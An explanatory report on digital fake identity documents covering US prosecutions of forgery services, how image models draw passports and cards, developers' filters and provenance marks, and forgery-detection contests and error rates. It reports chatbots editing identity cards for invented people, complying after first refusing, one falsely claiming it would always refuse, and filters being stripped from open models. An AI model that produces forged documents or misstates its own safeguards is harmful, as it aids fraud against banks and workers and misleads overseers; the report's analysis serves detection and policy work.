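The offence Nazarenko admitted falls under section 1028 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main federal law on identity-document fraud. The section covers producing, transferring or trafficking in false identification documents and carries up to 15 years in prison, or more in aggravated cases, according to Hoodline's *Manhattan Feds Sound Alarm as OnlyFake Cranks Out Scarily Real IDs* (2026).

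The section applies easily to a physical counterfeit, which is a card that one person makes and another can carry. OnlyFake's customers got an image file showing a card that had never existed. Prosecutors treated the file itself as the false document and called it a "Digital Fake ID".

Many banks and exchanges accept such a file in place of the document, so a forger could otherwise avoid the law by never printing anything.

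Section 1028 already covered some computer files, because its definition of a "document-making implement" includes templates and files used mainly to make false documents. That provision deals with the tools of forgery, but OnlyFake's pictures were finished products that were ready to upload.

The charges, which the Justice Department described as "among first ever" for digital fake identification documents, came after a similar case in New Jersey. In April 2021, federal prosecutors there unsealed an indictment against two men in Karachi, Pakistan, who had allegedly sold digital images of false passports, licences and identity cards since at least 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Charged with Producing False Identity Documents and Aggravated Identity Theft* names their business as SecondEye and describes three counts of transferring false identification documents.

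SecondEye allegedly offered documents associated with more than 200 countries and territories and advertised them to people banned from online services. One of its customers in 2017 was a member of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US presidential election. The agency later used the documents to support its accounts at a social media company. If the allegations are true, a trade in purely digital forgeries was running for a decade before OnlyFake, and well before image models could help make them.

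Both SecondEye defendants were fugitives when prosecutors announced the charges, so neither was in court to contest them. Nazarenko's case went further because he was in custody and pleaded guilty. His plea meant that no jury had to decide whether a picture of a card that never existed is a false identification document, so another defendant could still argue that it isn't.

### How many pictures OnlyFake sold

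Prosecutors say that customers used OnlyFake to generate at least 10,000 documents between about 2021 and 2024. At the advertised price of $15 each, the $1.2 million that Nazarenko forfeited would have paid for 80,000 documents, and for more if many customers received his bulk discounts on packages of up to 1,000. If customers generated only 10,000, they would have paid an average of $120 per document to reach that sum.

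The two official figures are consistent, because the 10,000 is a minimum, not an estimate of total sales. It is presumably the number that prosecutors could support with evidence.

The $1.2 million is firmer as an amount of money, since Nazarenko agreed to it and the Justice Department describes it as the proceeds of OnlyFake's activity, but it is a poor basis for counting pictures. Part of it could reflect a rise in the value of cryptocurrency he had kept, or income from something other than $15 pictures. The same announcement says customers paid at least "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which is another minimum and a vaguer one. The figure of 80,000 pictures is therefore a rough guess, based on a $15 price that Nazarenko may not have charged throughout. The true number could be well below that or somewhat above it.

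Neither total fits sales of 20,000 documents a day, the rate OnlyFake advertised. At that rate it would have made 10,000 pictures in half a day and 80,000 in four days. Spread over three years, 80,000 pictures is about 73 a day. The advertised rate may describe the software's capacity, but it doesn't measure sales.

None of the figures from the case measures how many pictures passed an identity check. A customer might have ordered ten versions of one licence before an exchange accepted it, or bought a package of 1,000 and used only a few.

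### VerifTools, TechTreek and the trade in templates

At least two less publicized services that operated during the same years as OnlyFake took in more money. The FBI's investigation of one of them, VerifTools, dates from August 2022, when agents uncovered a plot to get into cryptocurrency accounts with other people's personal details. VerifTools sold forged documents for all 50 US states and several foreign countries, and the FBI tested it by buying New Mexico driving licences. In August 2025, US authorities seized two of its domains and a blog, with help from Dutch police and prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* puts the illicit proceeds at about $6.4 million, more than five times what Nazarenko forfeited.

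In December 2025, prosecutors in Montana unsealed a nine-count indictment against Zahid Hasan, a 29-year-old from Dhaka, Bangladesh. They allege he ran the site TechTreek and a sister site, and they seized three of his domains. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses* lists his prices as $12 for a US passport template, $9.37 for a Social Security card and $14.05 for a Montana licence.

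| Service | Years | Advertised price | Money, according to US authorities | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecondEye | From at least 2011 | Not given; about $75 per transaction on average | Over $1.5 million in Bitcoin | Two men charged, both fugitives (2021) |
| OnlyFake | About 2021 to 2024 | About $15 a picture | $1.2 million forfeited | Guilty plea (2026) |
| VerifTools | Under investigation from 2022 | From $9 a document | About $6.4 million | Domains seized (2025) |
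| TechTreek | At least 2021 to 2025 | About $9 to $14 a template | Over $2.9 million, alleged | One man charged, domains seized (2025) |

SecondEye's average is its Bitcoin income divided by the roughly 20,000 transactions in the indictment. A transaction may have included several documents, so the table can't show how much prices fell between 2011 and 2021.

OnlyFake customers paid for one finished picture in one name. The Montana indictment alleges that TechTreek instead sold templates, which customers could fill in as often as they liked. The number of sales is therefore even less useful for estimating the number of forgeries, because a single $12 template could produce one false passport or many.

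TechTreek allegedly made $2.9 million in sales to about 1,400 customers, an average of roughly $2,070 each, which would buy more than 170 passport templates. Hardly anyone needs that many to open an account for himself, so many customers were probably resellers or organised fraudsters, unless the site made much of its money from other goods.

Prosecutors charged Hasan with six counts of transferring false identification documents, although he allegedly sold templates. This stretches the idea of a false document a little further than Nazarenko's case did, because an OnlyFake picture at least appeared to identify somebody. If Hasan ever stands trial, his lawyers may argue that a template is a tool for making false documents and becomes a false document only when a customer fills it in.

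Resistant AI estimates that hundreds or even thousands of sites offer similar services and notes that ordinary search engines list them. The estimate is rough, since the range is wide and the company has a commercial interest in a large number. But the four American cases alone involve sellers in Ukraine, Pakistan and Bangladesh, so the trade is unlikely to depend on any one of them. A seller whose domain is seized also still has his templates and can move to a new web address. Nazarenko made such a move in 2024, and Frank on Fraud found OnlyFake's website still online after his guilty plea.

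The Justice Department's announcements describe customers who wanted to open accounts, recover lost accounts or launder money. None mentions a labour recruiter, and none lists a visa or a foreign work permit among the goods. The closest item is the Social Security card, which an American employer can accept as evidence that a new worker is allowed to take the job, alongside separate proof of identity. The employer is supposed to examine the original card, in person or over live video, so a picture would work only if the employer skipped that step.

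A template service can sell only documents for which someone has made a template. OnlyFake offered passports from about 56 countries besides the United States, and sellers had reason to start with the documents that banks see most often. A recruiter who wanted a convincing image of a less common work permit would have had to either find someone to build the template or edit a genuine permit by hand, as Nazarenko once did.

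## What image models can draw, 2023 to 2026

With an image model, that recruiter might not need the template or the hand editing. He could describe the permit he wants, or supply a picture of a genuine one, and the model would draw it. The model can invent a face, alter part of a picture of a real document, or draw the whole picture, and how well it works depends on which of these he asks for.

### A face, an edit or a whole page

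Faces are the easiest of these to draw because no particular face is the correct one. StyleGAN, a face generator from the late 2010s, learned by setting a network that produced faces against another that tried to tell them from photographs. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) describes how researchers used it to fill the portrait boxes of sample identity documents without exposing a real person. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the portraits for *IDSPACE* from a published set of 10,000 generated faces, of which they counted 5,979 as suitable for identity documents.

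A forger who has to pass a live face check needs his own portrait on the document, which he can add by editing a picture.

In "inpainting", the user marks a region of a picture, such as the portrait or the surname, and the model fills it to match the surroundings. The rest of the document, including the emblem and the background pattern, should stay unchanged, but in Vinogradov's tests it often didn't. When he asked for a new portrait, models changed the texture of the whole card. Where a security pattern ran from the background into the portrait, they tended to smooth it away.

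Drawing the whole page is the hardest task because the issuing state has fixed the layout, the typeface and the position of every field, which leaves far more to get wrong. Xie and colleagues tried several models, mostly on Albanian identity cards, to make artificial documents for testing fraud-detection software.

| Model and job | What the team supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, whole card | 40 cards to learn from | No coherent card |
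| Stable Diffusion, whole card | 40 cards and a short text summary | Wrong layout, lettering and fine detail |
| Stable Diffusion, surname only | Up to 40 cards, with the surname marked | Layout mostly intact, surname often misspelled |
| GPT-4o, whole card | One sample card | Fields rearranged, old expiry date still there |
| GPT-image-1, whole card | One sample card | All personal details new, but a visibly different background |

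Xie and colleagues compared these models with their own template-filling system, and they report only one prompt for the two OpenAI models in the table. A user who tried more prompts might have got better pictures. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

Das, C and Ramachandra (2026) warn in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* that a forger can also use a model to help reconstruct a blank template, then fill in exact text with ordinary software. OnlyFake used templates in much the same way. If reconstruction works for less common documents, a shortage of ready-made templates will protect work permits less than it used to.

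### Why early models couldn't spell

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains, guided at each step by a numerical summary of the user's words. Exact spelling can get lost in that summary and in the way the model stores the picture.

In early versions, the summary comes from CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with captions. That training rewards capturing the overall meaning, and *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) attributes garbled lettering partly to CLIP's insensitivity to the exact shapes of characters. CLIP also accepts only 77 tokens, or word fragments, so Xie and colleagues had to fit the card's contents into one short line.

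The model then works on a compressed version of the picture, which *CustomText* (2024) gives as one reason small lettering fails. Early versions of Stable Diffusion compress the 192 colour values in each block of 8 by 8 pixels (three per pixel) into four numbers, a ratio of 48 to one. Each coded line on Eriksson's passport has 44 characters, so in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, each character is about 23 pixels wide, or less than three blocks. That leaves little room to record the difference between an 8 and a B, and microprinting is far smaller.

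Training does little to correct small errors such as a wrong digit in a passport number, because developers usually score a diffusion model on its average error across the whole picture. One wrong digit barely affects that average, but it means that a clerk who looks up the number is checking a different passport.

Image models are good at learning which things often appear together. When Vinogradov asked for California driving licences, several models added bears, the animal on the state flag. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) reports that SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, often produced unrecognisable characters when asked to render just 64 words.

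### How the lettering improved

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, a model that already handled text in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had previously sent image requests to a separate model, DALL·E. GPT-4o could presumably use its knowledge of spelling when drawing words. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists "reliably incorporating text into images" among the model's abilities.

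OpenAI has published little about the design, but other developers describe their own remedies. *TextPixs* (2025) processes the shapes of letters separately from the meaning of the words, and trains the model with feedback from text-recognition software that grades its lettering. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) addresses image compression. One version compresses images by only six to one, storing 128 numbers for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, and keeps the edges of letters crisp.

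By April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) advertised the ability to draw "dense text" and a mode that can search the web and reason before drawing.

The improvement is uneven across scripts. Das and colleagues made 200 attempts to edit text fields in English, Chinese and Bengali. The characters were properly formed in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese fields and 6% of the Bengali fields. If errors were independent, a card with ten English fields would still have about an 18% chance of at least one malformed field.

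Passports print the holder's name in Latin letters, but a work permit may be mostly in the script of the country that issued it. A deceptive recruiter has to convince the worker first, and a worker who has never read that script probably wouldn't notice malformed characters that an official there would notice at once.

Documents with no official layout are even easier for image models to imitate. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o could produce realistic pictures of bank transfers, doctors' letters and certificates. Job contracts and employers' letters should be no harder, because they have no set format either.

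### The passport of April 2025

Within two weeks of OpenAI's release, a Polish investor named Borys Musielak posted a replica of his own passport that he had made with GPT-4o in five minutes. He wrote that "most automated KYC systems would likely accept" it (quoted in Paganini, 2025, *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport*).

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Paganini's headline changed the prediction to "bypassing KYC", and The Times of India reported that the passport had passed checks used by Revolut and Binance. Musielak told L33tz, in *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs*, that the newspaper had made this up. He had never tried the picture on any identity check, and he was now sure it "would not pass any proper KYC".

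Musielak's two statements are hard to reconcile, and without a test both are guesses. He also invests in Authlogic, an electronic-identity company, and his original post recommended electronic identity wallets as the only way forward.

A replica is also an easy case, because the genuine passport supplies a real number and coded lines that match the printed details. A forger inventing an identity would have to get both right. Still, Musielak had shown that a consumer product would draw a recognisable passport for someone with no experience of forgery.

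Others soon made copies of India's Aadhaar identity cards and PAN tax cards, according to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*. ChatGPT then began rejecting such requests, and some of the documents it did produce carried labels such as "sample" or "not for official use".

### Sixteen models, 75 attempts

The broadest test so far comes from AI or Not, which sells software for detecting AI-made pictures. Its *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) describes 75 attempts to generate passports, driving licences and national identity cards from 17 countries, using 16 models from 14 vendors. In 69 attempts (92%), the model produced a document image of some quality.

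The headline is wrong because the 92% refers to attempts, not models. All 16 models produced at least one document image.

Many of those images were poor. In AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026), reviewers graded an image as high-fidelity if it looked plausible and had no noticeable defects, and as low-fidelity if they could recognise the document type but saw flaws such as wrong fonts or garbled microprint. Only five models reached the higher grade. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* nevertheless reported that most of the models could generate realistic documents.

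The sample is also too small to rank the models. Each model had an average of 4.7 attempts, and one that complied with only 55% of requests would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of complying with five out of five. AI or Not counts 33 jurisdictions, which averages about two attempts for each. Its announcement contains careless errors. The list of the "16 most populous" US states has 17 names and omits Ohio, one of the largest.

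AI or Not took its prompts from posts that had circulated on the social network X since 29 April. People tend to share prompts that have worked, so the 92% probably overstates how often the models would comply with an ordinary first request.

The audit found weaker safeguards in some developer interfaces, which other companies use to build a model into their own software. Two models refused to draw identity documents for children in their consumer apps but drew them through a developer interface. The gap matters more than its share of the 75 attempts suggests, because software can send requests through such an interface in bulk. But AI or Not reached those two models through an outside platform, and that platform's settings may have caused the gap.

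A block on children's documents would also miss forgeries that give a trafficked child an adult's age, which are the most useful kind for hiding her.

Human reviewers judged all the pictures, and AI or Not says it did not try them on working identity checks. Its results are therefore most relevant to an employer who glances at an emailed scan. Even there the evidence is thin, because the company doesn't say in its announcements how many reviewers took part or whether they saw genuine documents for comparison. The company also reports that its own detector caught every fake, but it gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every picture would also catch every fake.

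Vinogradov examined his pictures for signs of real printing and engraving, and concluded that people may overestimate the danger. He found smooth digital surfaces, distorted microtext and portraits without the tiny dots that a printer leaves. His study is qualitative and doesn't measure how often such flaws occur. Some models in the audit are also newer than those he tested. But the two studies differ mainly in their standard of inspection, since a picture that fools a clerk may not fool a document examiner. Vinogradov accepts that blur and compression hide the evidence an examiner needs, so an employer who allows low-quality pictures loses much of the protection these flaws provide.

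Neither study tested visas or work permits.

### What developers forbid and block

In *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, a report for the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab, Abrar writes that Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all prohibit using their systems for fraud. Dismislab found no public statement from Google or xAI that their models would always refuse to generate government identity documents. A ban on fraud gives a company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't prevent a model from generating a fake ID unless software enforces it.

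Dismislab gave the four companies' chatbots a sample Bangladeshi identity card and asked them to change the portrait and details to those of an invented man. Two complied and gave no warning. The other two warned about the law or their own policies and refused some of the changes, but still altered part of the card. Dismislab and AI or Not both found that chatbots sometimes complied after a refusal when the user tried again.

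The group then asked for Malaysian and Arizona cards in the names of Anwar Ibrahim and Donald Trump. One system that had partly altered the Bangladeshi card refused both. The refusals could equally mean that Bangladeshi documents get weaker protection or that famous people get stronger protection, because the test changed the country and the person together. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is also poor evidence of how they work, since one of the compliant chatbots later told Dismislab that it would "always refuse" such requests.

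OpenAI gives the fullest account of its safety filters. The Images 2.0 card describes software that checks a request before the model draws anything, then any uploaded pictures, and finally the finished image before the user sees it. In one test, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The model generated 685 such pictures, of which the filters caught 658 and missed 27.

Fewer than 1% of those prompts ended in a forbidden picture reaching the user, far below AI or Not's 92%, but the two tests counted different things. OpenAI tested every kind of forbidden content, including sex and violence, and counted a picture as a failure only if it broke company policy. AI or Not counted any identity document. If OpenAI's grader considered a fictional licence acceptable, a picture of one could count towards AI or Not's figure but not OpenAI's.

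OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a later version, reports results by category but gives no figure for identity documents. Forgery most plausibly belongs under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", where 2.86% of prompts got a forbidden picture past the main model's filters, the highest rate of any category.

OpenAI also monitors use after the fact. It says it suspends some accounts that show repeated misuse, but it describes this in connection with biological weapons and doesn't say how it treats forgery. Monitoring can reveal real cases. An article from The Atlantic copied in the AI Incident Database cites an OpenAI report on scammers who posed as lawyers and used an older image model to make a fake bar-association membership card. But the user may already have sent the picture by the time a company spots such a pattern.

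None of this protects against a model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can't see the requests, close an account or force the user to keep the filters. Abrar cites an investigation in which the Financial Times and the safety group Alice found that people could remove the protections from some openly released AI models within minutes. The investigation concerned requests about topics such as malware and biological weapons, but users can also remove an image filter that runs on their own machine.

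### Marks of origin

Some developers also mark the picture so that others can identify it later. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of the picture's origin to the file. Google DeepMind's SynthID places an invisible pattern in the pixels. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID alongside C2PA and opening a public verification tool. It later gave developers automated access to the tool, so an identity-checking service could test every upload.

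The C2PA record is easily lost. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and converting a picture to another format can also remove it. SynthID is harder to remove because it is part of the image, but a checker needs the right detector to find it. Das and colleagues warn that people can remove or alter such marks and that the receiving system may ignore them.

A mark is good evidence that an AI tool made or edited the picture. The absence of one is very weak evidence that the document is genuine, because a forger may have used a model that adds no marks or a template service that uses no image model. An honest applicant's upload could also carry a mark if she used an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of her real passport. A marked upload is therefore a reason to ask for a new photograph or the original document, not to reject her outright.

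### The case for allowing some documents

Refusing every request for a picture of an identity document would block honest work. A film may need a passport for a character, and a trainer may want a flawed visa for students to examine. ICAO's Utopian specimen serves a similar purpose.

Researchers have a stronger case for making synthetic documents, because they need them to train and test software that detects forgeries. Real documents are scarce and contain private information. Xie and colleagues cite a US government study that had to recruit 3,991 people to photograph their documents and faces. Their own synthetic collection contains 359,240 documents of ten European types, and people have downloaded parts of an earlier collection more than 11,000 times.

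This argument doesn't require consumer chatbots to draw passports for everyone. Xie and colleagues built their collection with specialised software because general models were too imprecise. A developer could give vetted researchers separate access and still refuse these requests from the public.

The developers' published rules mainly prohibit deception. They allow film props and visas made for training, but the software usually can't verify why someone wants a picture. A rule based on the picture itself would be easier to enforce. It might allow documents from invented countries, or ones with "specimen" printed across the portrait, and refuse an unmarked document from a real country whatever reason the user gives. This would barely affect film-makers, since audiences see a passport for only a second or two. It would hinder detection researchers more, because software trained on passports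 from invented countries may not recognise forged passports from real ones.

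## Detecting forged document images, and how common they are

A bank that receives thousands of passport pictures a day can't have an examiner study each one, so software usually makes the first decision. The software may look for mistakes in the document, traces of editing in the pixels, signs that the picture shows a screen or printout, or unusual details about the device that sent it. A service with many applicants can also look for the same background or portrait in different applications.

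### What the software looks for

Identity documents are in one way easier to check than most pictures, because the issuing state fixes the layout. Das and colleagues point out that genuine documents of one type and period look very alike, so software can flag a misplaced field or an odd typeface even in an unfamiliar kind of forgery. It can also check whether the fields are consistent with each other. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest entry from an Indian team called Reagvis. Its program read the birth, issue and expiry dates on each card and rejected any card whose dates were out of order or implied an implausible age. These rules cannot detect a forgery that changes only the surname. Together with two simple tests of edges and fonts, they raised a standard detector's score only from 0.706 to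 0.709 out of 1.

Other detectors examine the pixels instead of the contents. A camera leaves a faint pattern of noise across a picture, and a pasted or generated surname interrupts it. TruFor, a detector that many researchers build on, maps this noise and looks for patches that don't match their surroundings. Forgers can hide the join by blending the new patch into the old background. Shrinking the picture also destroys much of the evidence around small letters, so a service that shrinks uploads to save storage may weaken its own detector. If an image model generated the whole picture, there may be no mismatched patch to find.

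OCR Studio, a document-scanning company in Dubai, claims that its software finds low-level traces in documents made with ChatGPT, Midjourney and other generators. Biometric Update's *OCR Studio expands KYC fraud detection for AI-generated identity documents* gives no error rates for the product.

A detector can also learn to rely on differences unrelated to forgery. Sunlight, a team from Sun Yat-sen University in the same contest as Reagvis, noticed that the genuine pictures were saved at JPEG quality 95 and the forged ones at 75. A program could have scored well by measuring compression alone, but it would then have missed forgeries saved at a higher quality. Sunlight recompressed its training pictures at random quality settings, which makes that shortcut less useful.

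If a forger holds a false document up to the camera, either on a screen or as a printout, the picture contains other evidence of the forgery. A screen's pixel grid interferes with the grid of the camera's sensor and produces ripples called moiré patterns, while a printer leaves tiny dots. A forger who uploads the image file directly leaves neither, so detectors that depend on these signs have little to detect.

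Help Net Security's *Fraudsters feed the right face into identity checks through virtual cameras* describes what an identity-checking service can learn from the device and the session. It can look for signs of a virtual camera or an emulated phone, which forgers use in injection attacks. Better image models don't weaken this evidence, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the forgery. It may also expose somebody who submits a stolen but genuine photograph. An employer who receives a scan by email can't make these checks, because there is no session to examine.

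Comparing applications can expose forgeries that look genuine individually. Das and colleagues describe a system that groups documents by visual similarity. Its developers trained it on US cards, ran it on 20,448 Canadian ones, and used the groups to find 276 cases of physical forgery. Existing detectors had missed 222 of those, or 80%. The count leaves out forgeries that only the existing detectors caught and those that both methods missed, so 80% is not the existing detectors' overall miss rate.

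This kind of comparison needs many documents. A cleaning company that hires ten people a year will probably never see the same template twice. Workers with permits from the same recruiter could spot a repeated template only if they compared their permits.

### Why researchers invent documents

Researchers who train detectors have few real documents to work with, partly because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts how they may collect, store and share personal data. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) adds that authorities restrict tampering with official documents, which researchers have to do to make realistic forgeries.

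Some earlier researchers took specimen documents from the internet, erased the word "specimen", and treated the results as genuine. Erasing the word edits the image, so a detector trained on these images may learn to treat traces of editing as normal.

Das and colleagues audited nine public collections of document images and found only one derived from real identity documents. It consists of 48,400 small patches, cut from the Spanish identity cards of 30 people to protect their privacy. A patch can show ink and texture, but not whether the surname is in the right place.

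Companies that check identities hold real pictures from their customers and can train better detectors on them, but outsiders can't verify the results. Das and colleagues suggest letting researchers work with real documents inside controlled systems that don't release copies. The organisers of the DeepID contest did something similar in 2025. They ran the teams' submitted software on a disconnected server against 20,000 real documents that the teams never saw.

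### From mock cards to real ones

For training, the DeepID teams used FantasyID, a collection of invented identity cards that imitate the style of official documents without copying any. Its creators drew 13 designs in ten languages, added real faces from research collections and openly licensed photographs, and printed 362 plastic cards. They captured the cards with two phones and an office scanner, producing 1,086 genuine pictures. They then made digital forgeries by swapping faces and rewriting text with generative software.

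Korshunov and colleagues first tried four existing detectors on 300 genuine and 1,085 forged pictures, without training them on the new cards. They set each detector to miss 10% of forgeries on a separate group of pictures, then measured its errors on the test pictures.

| Detector | Forgeries missed, overall | Altered text missed | Swapped faces missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 4.0% | 0.1% or less | 28.0% | 47.7% |
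| TruFor | 4.9% | 0.1% or less | 34.7% | 62.0% |
| FatFormer | 6.5% | 1.1% to 16.8% | 24.0% | 92.3% |
| UniFD | 8.3% | 7.4% to 14.1% | 7.3% | 92.7% |

Even the best detector flagged nearly half the genuine cards. UniFD flagged almost everything, so its high detection rate for swapped faces doesn't show that it can recognize them. The overall figures overstate how well MMFusion and TruFor work, because 86% of the forgeries were text edits and those two detectors caught nearly all of them. They did worse on swapped faces because the face-swapping software blurred the join between the new face and the card, which hid the evidence they rely on.

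The contest tested whether training detectors on mock cards would help them with real ones. It ranked teams by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a detector's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Different mixes of errors can produce the same F1, so the score can't be converted into a missed-forgery or false-alarm rate.

Sunlight won with 0.991 on the mock cards but scored 0.719 on the real documents. UAM-Biometrics, a team from Madrid, rose from 0.712 to 0.788, the best score on real documents, although Korshunov and colleagues, who report these figures, write that every method did worse on the real ones. The team trained its detector to stay close to the general-purpose version it started from, which may have stopped the detector from relying on quirks of the mock cards.

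The hardest forgeries changed a single field, such as a birth date, and blended the new text smoothly into the background. No team's detector did better than chance on these. The organisers had trained the editing software on private data, an advantage that many forgers lack.

### Printed cards and unfamiliar countries

A second contest tested the detection of forgeries presented to a camera. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) used 23,851 pictures of identity cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. The fakes included cards shown on screens, prints on paper and plastic, and cards with altered portraits or other parts. It excluded forgeries that exist only as files.

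Teams in Track 1 trained their systems on 12,000 shared pictures of mock cards, while those in Track 2 could use any data they had. The table gives the share of genuine cards that each system wrongly flagged when the organisers set it to miss 10%, 5% or 1% of forgeries.

| System | 10% missed | 5% missed | 1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode, Track 2 winner | 2.56% | 9.08% | 23.04% |
| Dragons, Track 1 winner | 13.21% | 24.39% | 61.04% |
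| Idiap, Track 1 | 18.30% | 30.81% | 61.43% |
| Idiap, Track 2 | 57.22% | 70.20% | 87.72% |
| Best system of the 2024 contest | 46.06% | 65.82% | 90.70% |

Incode, a US identity-checking company, did far better than the previous year's winner, but cutting the share of forgeries it missed from 10% to 1% made its false-alarm rate nine times as high.

Incode trained on about 218,000 pictures, most of them of real documents. But when the Swiss research institute Idiap added about 54,000 pictures to the shared training set for Track 2, its false alarms at the 5% setting more than doubled. The added documents came mainly from Switzerland and neighbouring countries, while the test cards were all Latin American. Panama's cards were the hardest in both tracks, and the shared training set contained none of them.

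The comparison between tracks is flawed because Tapia and colleagues count 3,000 test pictures as genuine in Track 1 and as prints in Track 2. This gives 8,000 genuine pictures in Track 1 and 5,000 in Track 2, out of the same total. If the scoring followed those counts, the different labels could explain part of Idiap's decline.

Das and colleagues ran a smaller test that was closer to what a forger can do with an image model. They rebuilt card layouts from public reference pictures, replaced the text and faces with generative editing, and printed 140 cards on plastic. They photographed the cards with four devices to get 560 forged pictures, and mixed these with 136 pictures of genuine documents.

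Nine publicly available models, including general chatbots, missed between 24% and 37% of the forgeries at their normal settings. GPT-5 did best at the 5% setting but still flagged 32% of genuine documents. At the 1% setting, every model flagged more than 70% of genuine documents. Sunlight's contest-winning detector missed 25% of forgeries and flagged 62% of genuine documents at its normal setting.

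Sunlight had built its detector to find digital edits, so printed cards were an unfair test, but a bank can't control which kind of forgery it receives. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and four pictures of the same card aren't independent evidence. Newer chatbots may do better than GPT-5.

### The US government's test

Contest entries are often research prototypes, but the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and the results for document checks were poor. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven systems, which DHS identified only by number. The fraudulent documents came through a laboratory at Homeland Security Investigations, the agency that led the Georgia farm case.

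Only two of the seven systems met the minimum standard for catching forgeries, three met the standard for accepting genuine documents, and one met both. System 5 rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. System 4 accepted over 10% of forged licences but less than 3% of genuine ones.

Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* claims that its own product did best, accepting 0.88% of forgeries and rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents. Those figures fit Biometric Update's description of the best anonymous system. Microblink puts the DHS standard at 10% for each kind of error, which is also the NIST limit for automated document inspection. If that is right, six of the seven systems would not have met the NIST limits in this test.

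It is unclear how many kinds of document the test covered. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Either way, the test provides little evidence about foreign passports or work permits, which a system trained for American customers may rarely process.

DHS found document checks difficult in an earlier round with 12 participants but never released the full results, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*. Face matching went better in the 2025 rally, where 10 of 16 systems met the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But face matching is little help against a digital forgery that carries the applicant's own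 portrait.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that, in the earlier round, DHS also found that error rates in its tests of face checks varied significantly with the type of phone. If document checks have the same weakness, an honest worker could fail one because of her phone.

### What the error rates mean for applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a service and 1% of them submit forged documents. The software misses 5% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine documents. These numbers are illustrative, and the false-alarm rate is lower than any contest system above achieved at that setting.

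| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| Forged documents | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software catches 950 of the 1,000 forgeries, but it also flags 1,980 honest people. Only 32% of the 2,930 people flagged are forgers, because honest applicants outnumber forgers by 99 to one and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

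At Incode's false-alarm rate in the contest, about 9%, the software would flag nearly 9,000 honest people, and only about a tenth of everyone flagged would be forgers. If forgeries were rarer, at one applicant in 1,000, fewer than one in 20 people flagged would be a forger at the original 2% false-alarm rate.

A flag should therefore lead to a review by a trained person. An employer who treats it as proof will turn away mostly honest people. Das and colleagues warn that detectors can make systematic errors for people who hold documents from countries or in scripts that the training data covers poorly. A migrant worker with a genuine but unfamiliar permit is more likely to be among the 1,980 wrongly flagged.

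Acceptance is stronger evidence in this example, since only about one in 1,900 accepted applicants has a forged document. But 50 open accounts may be enough for whoever ordered the forgeries.

### What Entrust counts

Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, publishes an annual report on the fraud it detects. Its November 2026 edition reported that the rate of document fraud had fallen by 19% in a year. According to Help Net Security, physical counterfeits made up 61.1% of fraudulent document submissions, and detections of deepfakes rose by 165%.

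Deepfake detections rose by 165%, and by 462% in Europe, but without the starting numbers these increases don't show whether deepfakes are common. Help Net Security discusses generated identity documents together with generated photographs and videos of people, so the increase could come largely from fake faces rather than forged documents.

The 61.1% also doesn't measure how many documents people made without AI. A forger can design a card with an image model and print it on plastic, as Das and colleagues did, and a service that sorts forgeries by their physical form would count the result as a physical counterfeit. It might also put a good generated picture of a card lying on a carpet in that category if nobody realised that the card had never existed.

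Earlier editions of Entrust's report stressed digital forgeries, so a large majority of physical counterfeits looks like a reversal. Criminals may have gone back to printing, but Entrust may also have changed its categories or gained customers in different countries, so the apparent reversal is weak evidence about forgers unless the definitions and the mix of customers stayed the same. Location matters because digital forgeries led in Italy, physical counterfeits dominated in Spain, and the Asia-Pacific region had the highest share of digital forgeries. If Entrust gained many Spanish customers and lost Italian ones, the worldwide share of physical counterfeits would rise even if no forger changed methods.

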